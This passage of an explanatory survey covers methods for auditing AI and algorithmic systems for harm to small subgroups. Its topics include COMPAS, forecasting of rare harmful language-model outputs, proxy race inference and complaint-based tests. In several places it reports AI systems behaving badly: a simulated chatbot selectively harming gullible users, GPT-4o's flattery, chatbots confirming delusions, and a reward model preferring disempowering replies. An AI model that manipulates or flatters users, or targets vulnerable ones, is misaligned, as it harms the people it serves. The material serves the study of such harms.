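They also applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès searched combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Among African-American defendants, they flagged mainly the younger ones. An audit by race alone would have missed that young people of other races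 faced a similar problem.

Which groups appeared disadvantaged depended on the measure. Among defendants labeled high-risk, African-American defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, so by this measure the label did not overstate their risk. The procedure instead flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom a high-risk label was correct less often than average. Correcting for many comparisons guards against chance findings, but the auditor still has to decide which errors matter.

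### Testing whether any subgroup is badly calibrated

With limited data, an auditor may be able to show that a model is badly calibrated for some subgroup without being able to identify which one. In *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) present a test for whether such a subgroup exists. They point out that methods for finding or correcting these subgroups typically need at least tens of thousands of observations to give any guarantee.

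Their basic procedure splits the audit data in two. The auditor trains several models on one part to predict the system's errors, meaning the actual outcome minus the predicted probability. To look for underestimated risk, the auditor uses these models to sort the people in the other part from largest predicted error to smallest. The auditor then goes down the list, adding up each person's actual error minus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and giving more weight to people with larger predicted errors. If a model has detected a subgroup whose risk is underestimated, the subgroup's members are near the top of the list, so the total rises to a peak and then falls.

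Even an adequate system would show some peak by chance, so the auditor simulates outcomes as if every prediction were wrong by exactly the tolerance, finds the highest peak across all the error models, and repeats this many times. The system fails if its real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. The simulations include the same search for the best model and stopping point, so the comparison accounts for it. This limits false alarms to 5% at any sample size. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues used a version that reuses the data more efficiently, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in large samples.

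They tested a model that predicts readmissions at a San Francisco hospital and found that it overestimated some patients' risk. The total peaked early, which suggests that these patients form a small subgroup. After the predicted risk, the most useful variable for finding them was how often they had been in contact with the hospital, which is not a standard demographic category. A model for detecting toxic comments underestimated toxicity much more widely.

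The new test detected bad calibration more often than the alternatives in all of Feng and colleagues' comparisons. There is little evidence about very small subgroups, though, because the badly calibrated subgroups in the main simulations made up 30% to 80% of the population. The test's performance also depends on which error models are used. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was poor at finding mistakes in another random forest, because the audited model had already learned most of what that method could learn. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend trying several kinds of model.

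### Forecasting a language model's worst query

Language models make rare harms harder to count because people send so many queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new OpenAI models answer messages from real past conversations to estimate how often the models would misbehave. They covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and aimed to detect new kinds of misbehavior that occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is 90%.

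In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before seeing one. A model's responses vary, so the same query may produce a harmful response once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful response its elicitation probability, *p*. Queries that produced no harm when tried once can still differ greatly in *p*, and the highest values show how close the model came to failing.

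To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and extend the line to rarer queries. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06% and one in 1,000 has one above 6.6%, which is a rise of 1 in the score. If the score rises by 1 again, one query in 10,000 will produce harm more than 37% of the time.

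The main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers sampled 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), but most of the probabilities were tiny because the researchers measured the chance that a query would produce one exact harmful sentence.

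In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would produce harm more than half the time. The method is therefore useful as a warning, but real deployments involve billions of queries, far more than the tests covered.

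### Estimating rare outputs for one query

Measuring an elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. If a query produces harm once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts would show none 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

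They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, and sample responses from that version. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to write a given response, that response counts as a thousandth of a hit. For *k* responses *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the estimate is

(1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ)

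where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the response under the original and unsafe versions. On average the estimate is exactly right. How much it varies depends on how well the unsafe version imitates the harmful responses that the original would give, so the researchers tune it on a tenth of the queries.

They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000, and 500 were sometimes enough. They could not check the smallest estimates by brute force, because 10,000 attempts are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. A second model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes affect both kinds of estimate.

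Testing only one response per request greatly understated the risk. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also affected the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. People who phrase things differently can therefore face very different risks from the same model.

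Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst query in a larger set. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and used a random 30% of these 7,725 queries to predict the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but nearly every request must have had rewordings in both sets, so the experiment did not test the forecasts on new kinds of request.

That method needs access to the model's weights, so it is not a behavioral audit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. In each round, the method keeps the prompts with the most severe responses and searches for similar ones. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behavior that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, it could estimate how often models produced extremely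 long responses. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that the probabilities do not estimate how common the behavior is in real use.

### Users whom the evaluation lacked

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. Even when the assumption holds, a forecast can fail if a rare kind of user is missing from the evaluation. Suppose a chatbot harms only a subgroup that sends one query in 1,000. An evaluation of 1,000 random queries has a 37% chance of containing none from that subgroup, in which case the forecast is based only on how the chatbot treats everyone else. A deployment of a million queries would contain about 1,000 from the subgroup.

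Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyze this error in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Some of the error in any forecast is noise from the particular queries sampled, and some arises when the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line. Leaving a rare, dangerous kind of input out of the evaluation adds an error that always makes the forecast too low. More evaluation data help if they include that kind of input. But if a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can succeed.

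An optimizer that targets a subgroup can create this situation. The selective chatbot treated most users properly, so their conversations may not have come close to harm. A forecast works best when a model's failures are extreme cases of a weakness that also appears in milder forms elsewhere.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models to make such forecasts accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. But it used examples of the rare attacks, so it doesn't help with a kind of user the developer has not thought of.

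### What a measured gap means

An auditor who finds a gap between subgroups that chance cannot explain may still not know its cause. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a gap may reflect differences in the data rather than a worse model for one subgroup. Even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently on subgroups whose circumstances differ.

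Suppose routine patients have a 10% risk of a complication and complex patients a 40% risk, regardless of age. A hospital's model estimates these risks exactly and predicts "no complication" for everyone. It is right for 90% of routine patients and 60% of complex ones. If 80% of younger patients are routine and 80% of older patients are complex, the model is right for 84% of younger patients and 66% of older ones. The gap is 18 percentage points, even though no model with the same information could be more accurate for either group.

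Pfohl and colleagues ask auditors to add a controlled comparison, in which they reweight the whole population to match the subgroup on some variable and then compare the model's performance on the two. Here, reweighting all patients so that 80% are complex gives an accuracy of 66%, the same as for older patients, so the mix of cases explains the whole gap. If the model had done worse on older patients than on younger ones with the same risk, part of the gap would have remained unexplained.

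The right variable to control for depends on why the subgroups differ, so the researchers also ask auditors to state their causal assumptions. If the outcome depends on people's recorded attributes in the same way in every subgroup, controlling for those attributes is enough. If a disease is more common in one subgroup but has the same symptoms in all of them, the auditor should control for the outcome, provided that the model does not use subgroup membership. If the same attributes imply different risks in different subgroups, neither control is enough. The comparison is a test of conditional independence, which checks whether predictions and outcomes are still related to subgroup membership among people with the same value of the control variable.

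On US census data, differences in recorded attributes explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrollment in public health insurance. The researchers did not know the true causes in either case, so the result describes the gaps but does not show whether the underlying differences were fair.

Controlling for a variable can also hide real failures. Pfohl and colleagues warn that auditors who do this may be unable to tell a difficult case from a badly fitted model. If the hospital's model did poorly on complex patients because its developer had collected little data on them, an auditor using the controlled comparison would still attribute the gap to the mix of cases. The comparison may also be invalid if the records are unrepresentative and the auditor doesn't know how the hospital selected them.

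The risk is greater when an optimizer targets people. In the chatbot experiments, the model used notes about each user to select which users to harm. Controlling for those notes would remove the gap between gullible users and others, because users with the same notes get similar treatment. An auditor can reasonably control for a case's difficulty, which limits how well any system could do, but not for the signal the optimizer uses to choose its targets.

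## Subgroups the auditor cannot observe and systems that respond to audits

An auditor can search only for subgroups defined by recorded attributes, but an optimizer may choose its targets by other attributes. The model of Kearns and colleagues allows for this by letting the system use attributes that the auditor never sees. Most audits also assume that the system stays the same and gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else.

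### Harm tied to a hidden attribute

Suppose an insurer overcharges the 2% of customers whose browsing history shows that they never compare prices, and nobody else. The auditor knows customers' ages but not their browsing histories. Among customers over 65, 4% never compare prices, while among younger customers 1.5% never do. Under the subgroup standard, the figures are:

| Subgroup | Size | Overcharge rate | Deviation from the 2% average | Product |
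|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never compares prices (hidden) | 2% | 100% | 98 points | 1.96% |
| Over 65 | 20% | 4% | 2 points | 0.4% |
| 65 or under | 80% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.4% |

With *γ* at 1%, the insurer would fail if the auditor had the browsing histories, but it passes an audit by age. Detecting a product of 0.4% takes about 24 times as much data as detecting one of 1.96%. Even if the auditor collected that much data, a refund for everyone over 65 would go mostly to people who had paid the normal price and would miss 60% of the overcharged customers.

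In this example, the overcharge rate in any visible subgroup equals the share of its members who never compare prices. If that habit were unrelated to age, every age group would have a rate of 2%, and no amount of data on age would reveal the targeted group. Searching more subgroups helps only if some combination of visible attributes predicts the hidden one. The same is true of a chatbot that responds to a user's tone, although an auditor who has the messages can measure tone and add it to the search.

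Tests that change one detail at a time have the same limit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that reruns each hiring decision after neutralizing chosen proxies for protected traits. The method needs only two queries per decision and supports every flag with a concrete change in the outcome. But it cannot detect the influence of a proxy that the auditor did not include.

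### Guessing who belongs to a subgroup

Sometimes the auditor knows which attribute matters but lacks data on it. According to Tomar, most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. A common substitute in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It starts with the racial breakdown of people with that surname, then gives more weight to races whose members are more likely to live in that area.

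*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines how such guesses affect audits of the algorithms that decide who sees an ad. In these audits, researchers run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare the share of Black users among those who see each ad. Market conditions affect both ads equally, so a difference suggests that the algorithm caused it. The researchers need to know the audience's race, but only a few states record race in their public voter lists.

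In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, BISG was often wrong when it assigned any race with a probability above 50%. Of the people it labeled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labeled white, 14% were Black. Suppose an algorithm shows the first of two ads to Black users 20% less often than the second, and to everyone else 20% more often. In an audience that is half Black and half white, Black users make up 40% of those who see the first ad and 50% of those who see the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the audience is instead split evenly by BISG label, with the error rates above, the measured gap is only 3.3 points, because each labeled group mixes people whom the algorithm treats differently.

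Imana and colleagues proved that, in their model, errors in inferring race always shrink a real gap and never create one where none exists. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, when the algorithm reduced delivery to Black users by roughly 8% to 26%, an auditor who ignored these errors missed the skew, while an auditor who knew everyone's true race would have detected it. Larger audiences and a stricter cutoff for assigning race narrowed this range, but a stricter cutoff excludes people whose names are less closely tied to race.

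Their correction starts with error rates measured on people whose race is known. The auditor uses these rates and the platform's totals for the first ad to solve two equations for two unknowns, the overall delivery rate and the skew. The auditor then estimates how many Black and white users really saw each ad and repeats the significance test with those numbers. In the simulations, the corrected test detected the skew that the uncorrected one missed.

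The correction gives a better estimate of the size of the skew, but the significance test built on it produces too many false positives. In the example above, the correction would raise the test statistic from about 1.2 to 3.3 without any new data, and anything above about 1.6 counts as significant. It magnifies whatever difference the auditor measured, including one that arose by chance, so an algorithm with no skew would fail more often than the intended 5% of the time. The simulations could not reveal these false positives because they used expected numbers of recipients, without random variation. It would be safer to use a larger audience.

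Errors in inferring group membership can make disparities look larger or smaller. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines car insurance premiums in North Carolina using both guessed and self-reported race. Mislabeling people mixes the groups, which shrinks the measured differences between them. But the errors also varied with each area's racial makeup and economic conditions, and were still correlated with prices after statistical controls, which can push an estimate in either direction. This matters for enforcement because US regulators have used guessed race in cases against car lenders since 2013, and Colorado has considered using it in draft insurance rules.

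### Worst-case bounds and uncertain membership

An auditor who knows only how often guesses about subgroup membership are wrong can still calculate a worst case. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) does this for prediction errors weighted by subgroup size. The paper proves that the true weighted error exceeds the one measured on the guessed subgroup by at most the share of the population that the guesses misclassify. A tighter bound applies when the predictions are very accurate.

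The bound is useful for large groups but not for small ones. If the guesses misclassify 2% of the population, the bound allows an extra weighted error of 2 points. That means an error of 4 points in the average prediction for a subgroup that is half the population, but 40 points for a subgroup that is 5% of it. A rule that assigned nobody to a subgroup of 1% would be wrong about only 1% of people, so a low error rate is weak evidence that the guesses identify a small subgroup accurately.

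Assigning each person to their most likely group can also make a small group disappear from an audit. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of belonging to a small group and a 60% chance of belonging to a large one. The auditor would assign all 100 to the large group and count none of the errors they suffer toward the small one. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) also considers dividing each error in proportion to these chances, which would attribute 40% of it to the small group. This is better for auditing small groups.

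Dai and colleagues also showed that a predictor can be well calibrated for groups that nobody has identified. Their algorithm makes predictions that work for every plausible way of sorting people into groups. Its total calibration error over *T* predictions grows in proportion to √*T*, compared with *T*^(2/3) for the method that sorts people first. For a million predictions, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. But the proof assumes that no group is vanishingly small, and that once a person's features are known, their group makes no further difference to the outcome. The insurer's hidden subgroup violates the second assumption, because two customers of the same age can pay different prices.

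### Audits of a system that will change

An audit describes a system at one time, and the owner may have good reasons to change the system afterwards. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines what an auditor can approve in advance. The owner supplies decisions from the current model and names a class of models that it may switch to, such as neural networks of a certain design. The auditor estimates the difference in acceptance rates between two groups, then looks in that class for models with the same difference. A "weak" audit finds one such model, while a "strong" audit finds all of them.

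This approach gives owners more freedom than an earlier one by Yan and Zhang, which required an updated model to repeat the old model's answers on cases chosen to identify the old model. An owner who met that requirement could hardly change the model.

The amount of data needed for a weak audit depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the statistical parity (SP) dimension, which measures how many different patterns of group treatment the class can produce. With two men and one woman, for example, there are eight ways to accept or reject the three people, but only five possible differences between the men's and the woman's acceptance rates. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, and a weak audit is possible only if the SP dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither a weak nor a strong audit is possible. Even with a finite VC dimension, finding every suitable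 model in an infinite class is generally intractable, so the researchers sampled models from the class and estimated what share qualified.

They tested this on the COMPAS criminal-justice data and a dataset of student performance, replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labeled cases, the estimated difference between groups was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. Both errors exceed the 0.5-point tolerance they had set.

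A larger problem for concentrated harm is that an update can preserve the audited difference and still harm a subgroup. Suppose an update replaces a system that accepts half the people in every combination of race and sex with one that accepts only Black men and white women. The difference between men and women remains zero, so the update qualifies. To prevent this, the auditor would have to require that the update preserve the result for every subgroup in a rich class, which these theorems don't cover. Auditing again after each update is often simpler, because estimating a single difference directly takes no more data for a complicated model than for a simple one.

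### Checks on whether answers are honest

Auditors can also test whether the answers they receive match the system's normal behavior. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that auditors collect cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter should clearly allow. A reasonably accurate system will get most of these cases right, so too many errors suggest that the owner has altered the answers. The paper proves that the check offers no protection if the owner knows what the auditor is comparing the answers with, so the auditor has to keep this information private. An auditor who tolerates too few errors may accuse an honest owner whose system is inaccurate, while one who tolerates too many may miss altered answers.

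A second safeguard is to keep the owner from knowing which cases the auditor checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the owner and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000, and the owner commits to an answer for each. The auditor picks 400 at random and looks up those answers using private information retrieval, an encryption technique that hides from the owner which entries the auditor reads. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600 answers.

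Some of the chosen cases are checks, for which the auditor already has the system's real answer, perhaps from its public service. Suppose 10% of the committed answers differ from the real ones, and each check has an 80% chance of looking like any other case. The probability that 20 checks expose the discrepancy is

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.1)²⁰ = 81%

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for datasets on credit, criminal justice and hate speech. Hiding the audited cases often roughly doubled the chance of detecting altered answers. The true gain may be smaller, because the calculation uses a number of altered answers that would be enough to pass the audit but may not be the minimum. The protocol also gave small groups little protection. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, 50 checks were still very unlikely to detect altered answers.

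### An active auditor that tolerates altered answers

A third approach is designed to reach the right conclusion even if some answers are false. Ajarra and Basu's later paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), describes an auditor that chooses its questions as it goes. Each question, called a cross-group query, contains one person from every protected group, and the owner reports only how the decisions compare. For a man and a woman applying for loans, the response is 1 if the system approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. If the auditor draws the people at random from their groups, the average response equals the difference between the groups' approval rates.

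The auditor starts with a class of candidate rules, which the paper calls bias probes, for predicting these responses. It draws random pairs from a pool and submits a pair only if the remaining candidates disagree about the response. Each honest response eliminates the candidates that predicted it wrongly. The auditor then uses a surviving rule to estimate the difference between groups and to look for features associated with larger differences. On COMPAS, one such feature was the number of prior arrests.

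The number of queries this takes depends mainly on how many different queries the auditor might need to rule out candidate rules that each differ from a baseline rule on a single query. If that number is finite, the queries needed for high precision grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so halving the error adds a roughly constant number of queries instead of doubling the total. The auditor still needs a larger pool of people to draw from. The bound on queries assumes that the class contains the right rule.

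To allow for false responses, the auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common response. This works if the owner has a less than one-half chance of altering any given response, whatever has happened earlier in the audit, and if similar queries usually have the same honest response. The paper requires each kind of error to occur less than half the time, but the proof also needs their combined rate to be below half. If the owner alters 40% of responses, at most about 17% of similar queries may have a different honest response.

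The number of repetitions needed per query rises steeply near that limit. For an audit of 1,000 queries with 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives 34 repetitions per query when the combined error rate is 10%, and 530 when it is 40%. The first assumption must also hold for every query, not just on average, so the guarantee does not cover a small subgroup for which most responses are false.

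In experiments without altered responses, the active auditor generally had much smaller errors after 1,000 queries than two alternatives, one that estimated the difference directly and one that reconstructed the model first, although reconstruction was sometimes exact. With a linear model trained on COMPAS and a 40% chance of alteration, the active auditor's error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while the error from reconstruction rose from 0 to 7.4 points. The altered responses hid the unfairness from the reconstruction method in one of five runs and from the active auditor in none. Five runs are too few to estimate how often the active auditor would fail, and the experiments measured differences between whole protected groups, not harm in small subgroups within them.

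### Access and confidentiality

Owners restrict audits partly because each answer reveals something about the model, and enough answers would let someone copy it. Ajarra and Basu measure this leakage by how far an audit narrows down the possible models. If an auditor starts with 1,000 candidates and 20 still fit the responses, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In their experiments, cross-group queries leaked much less than queries about individual decisions. They also proved that it is computationally hard, in the worst case, to find a small set of cross-group queries that identifies the model, though a particular model may be easier to identify.

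The restriction that protects the model can also hide harm. Suppose the insurer overcharges 2% of men and 2% of women, and an auditor compares random pairs. The average response is zero. About 4% of responses are 1 or −1, which shows that the insurer doesn't treat everyone alike, but the auditor would see the same pattern if the insurer overcharged 98% of each group. An auditor who wants to know how many people the system harms, or to check a certificate for a subgroup, needs to see some individual decisions.

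An auditor can gain more access without increasing the owner's exposure. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, hiding the auditor's choices requires the owner to do more labeling but reveals no more answers than an ordinary audit of the same size. Looking up one answer in a one-gigabyte database takes about an eighth of a second.

Hidden attributes are harder to handle this way, because an auditor has to know that browsing history matters before asking for it. Obtaining the histories would also expose customers' private information and the insurer's methods. The insurer could let an evaluator search the records on site, or at least disclose what kinds of data its pricing system uses. Disclosing the data types would reveal far less than sharing the model or the records, and it would give the auditor a reason to test browsing history.

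## Finding harmed subgroups from user reports and deployment records

People harmed by a system know their own circumstances, so their complaints can sometimes point an auditor to an attribute missing from the audit data. Auditors can also look in a company's records of real use.

### Turning complaints into a test

One complaint is weak evidence, since any system with millions of users will fail some of them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) describes a test for whether any subgroup files a disproportionate share of reports. The auditor lists the subgroups in advance, finds each one's share of all users, and records the attributes of everyone who files a report. The test flags a subgroup that makes up a share *a* of users when there is strong evidence that it files more than *βa* of the reports, where the auditor chooses *β*. If *β* is 2, a subgroup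 that makes up 10% of users must file clearly more than 20% of reports to be flagged.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the auditor wants an alarm as early as possible. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would give chance too many opportunities to cause a false alarm. The version that Dai and colleagues found the best compromise treats the reports as a series of bets. For each subgroup, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from a member. If *x* is 1 for a member and 0 for anyone else, each report multiplies the money by

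1 + *λ*(*x* − *βa*)

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The method adjusts *λ* as reports come in, but suppose it stays at 0.5. In the example, the money grows by 40% when a member reports and shrinks by 10% when someone else does. If members file 20% of reports, these changes cancel out on average. If members file 40%, the money typically grows by about 7% per report.

The auditor flags a subgroup once its money reaches the number of subgroups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm, which is $290 for 29 subgroups and a 10% chance. A gambler without an edge has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, so the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 29 subgroups is at most 10%, however long the auditor keeps watching. The subgroup that files 40% of reports reaches $290 after about 80 reports.

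The test works especially well when harm is concentrated. In the earlier example, the subgroup makes up 0.1% of the population, and the system harms half of its members and 1% of everyone else. The subgroup's three harmful results did not stand out in 6,000 random tests. But if all harmed people are equally likely to complain and nobody else does, the subgroup accounts for 4.8% of complaints, which is 48 times its share of the population. The betting test flags it after about 310 complaints. If one harmed person in a hundred complains, collecting that many complaints takes about three million users. A popular chatbot has that many users, but most employers do not.

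The number of complaints needed grows slowly with the number of subgroups searched, from about 310 for 29 subgroups to about 1,200 for all 387 million combinations of 18 attributes. The harder part would be finding out how common each combination is among users and persuading people who complain to disclose 18 facts about themselves.

### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

A subgroup may file more reports because its members are more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming that the number of reports per harmed person is at most *b* times as high in the subgroup as in the whole population. A flag then means that the subgroup's harm rate is at least *β*/*b* times the average. If *β* is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, members of a flagged subgroup are harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average. The auditor can't determine *b* from the reports alone, so they have to assume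 a value or estimate it from other data.

The researchers first replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 subgroups defined by age and sex. With *β* set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst affected. This comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. Health professionals can also diagnose myocarditis and have to report some of these cases, whereas few harms from a chatbot are as easy to recognize.

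The second experiment used real mortgage data but simulated reports. The data covered about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders in 2019, and the harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Dai and colleagues compared 115 combinations of race, sex and age under three patterns of reporting. These are the betting test's averages over 100 runs, where relative risk is the first flagged subgroup's true harm rate divided by the average:

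| Who reports | Reports needed, *β* = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, *β* = 1.6 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 2,714 | 1.75 |
| Mainly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 1,688 | 1.71 |

The test found subgroups at real risk even when most reports came from people with poor finances, whose refusals did not count as harm. This result is better than the theory guarantees, because one subgroup filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as average under that pattern, so a flag at *β* = 1.6 guarantees only a relative risk of 0.59. A faster version of the test needed only 271 reports under the same pattern, but the subgroups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. In all three simulations, an applicant's willingness to report depended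 only on their finances, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if some races or age groups were more willing to report than others with the same finances.

### Victims who do not complain

The assumption about *b* guards only against subgroups that complain too much, so the test can miss a harmed subgroup that complains too little. If harmed members of the 0.1% subgroup were one-fiftieth as likely to complain as other harmed people, they would supply 0.1% of complaints. That matches their share of the population, so there would be no excess for the test to detect. This weakness is serious when the harm consists of being misled, because misled people may not complain. In the simulated chatbot experiments, gameable users rewarded the replies that harmed them.

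Complaints on social media have a similar gap, because many failures affect few people and make for dull posts. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that complaints about the withdrawn GPT-4o update spread quickly because the flattery seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. They contrast this with Reddit threads about people who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, which led to no comparable public response from OpenAI.

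The formal reporting system that Dai and colleagues propose could accept reports from users' friends and relatives, who may notice a delusion that the user welcomes. Someone also has to analyze the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns across complaints led to enforcement. A company that collects its own reports can fix a problem fastest but can also ignore or conceal it. An outside group can apply public pressure, but it has less information and often depends on temporary funding.

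### User-centered audits

Both kinds of reporting system still need a way to describe who was harmed, and demographic categories may do this badly when a system adapts to each user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) criticizes audits that send isolated prompts to a model with no memory of the user and then compare broad groups. Two women of the same age and race can get different replies because their past conversations differ, and even the same reply can seem thoughtful to one and stereotyped to the other. A user's view can also change over time, as when food suggestions that once seemed considerate begin to feel like a stereotype.

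Cha proposes that users mark harmful replies during a conversation and explain the problem if they wish. Other people with similar experiences could adopt, edit or reject that description instead of writing their own. The marks would affect how the system treats the user afterwards, and the records would preserve disagreements within a group. The proposal includes no experiment, but unlike demographic comparisons, it would let an auditor start with people who recognize the same harm and then look for what they have in common, which might be a habit or a shared history with the system.

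Cha discusses the proposal's drawbacks. People whom the default settings serve badly would do most of the correcting and might have to disclose the most about themselves. The proposal also covers only harms that users recognize and feel bad about, so it shares the main weakness of complaints. Using the marks to steer the system could make that weakness worse, because a chatbot that learned what each user objects to might stop offending people while continuing to encourage whatever harmful behavior they enjoy.

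### Harm rates in real conversations

Studies of conversation records can include people who never complain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that depend on their values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

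Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion about government surveillance, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of one in 6,000 for handing over decisions. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. This is probably an underestimate, because many people act after the conversation ends.

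The averages hid large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its average just by attracting more programmers. The rates also rose with signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or a mental health crisis. This makes vulnerable users a subgroup worth examining, but it doesn't show that Claude treated them differently from others who asked for the same thing, because they may have asked for validation more often.

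Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, as some did after sending messages it had drafted. People who regret sending a message would therefore be more likely to report a problem than people who have come to believe in a conspiracy. The data do not prove that the harmful content caused the approval, because people choose whether to rate a conversation and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply.

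The finding matters for training as well as for audits. The researchers tested a reward model on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Although the reward model's developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

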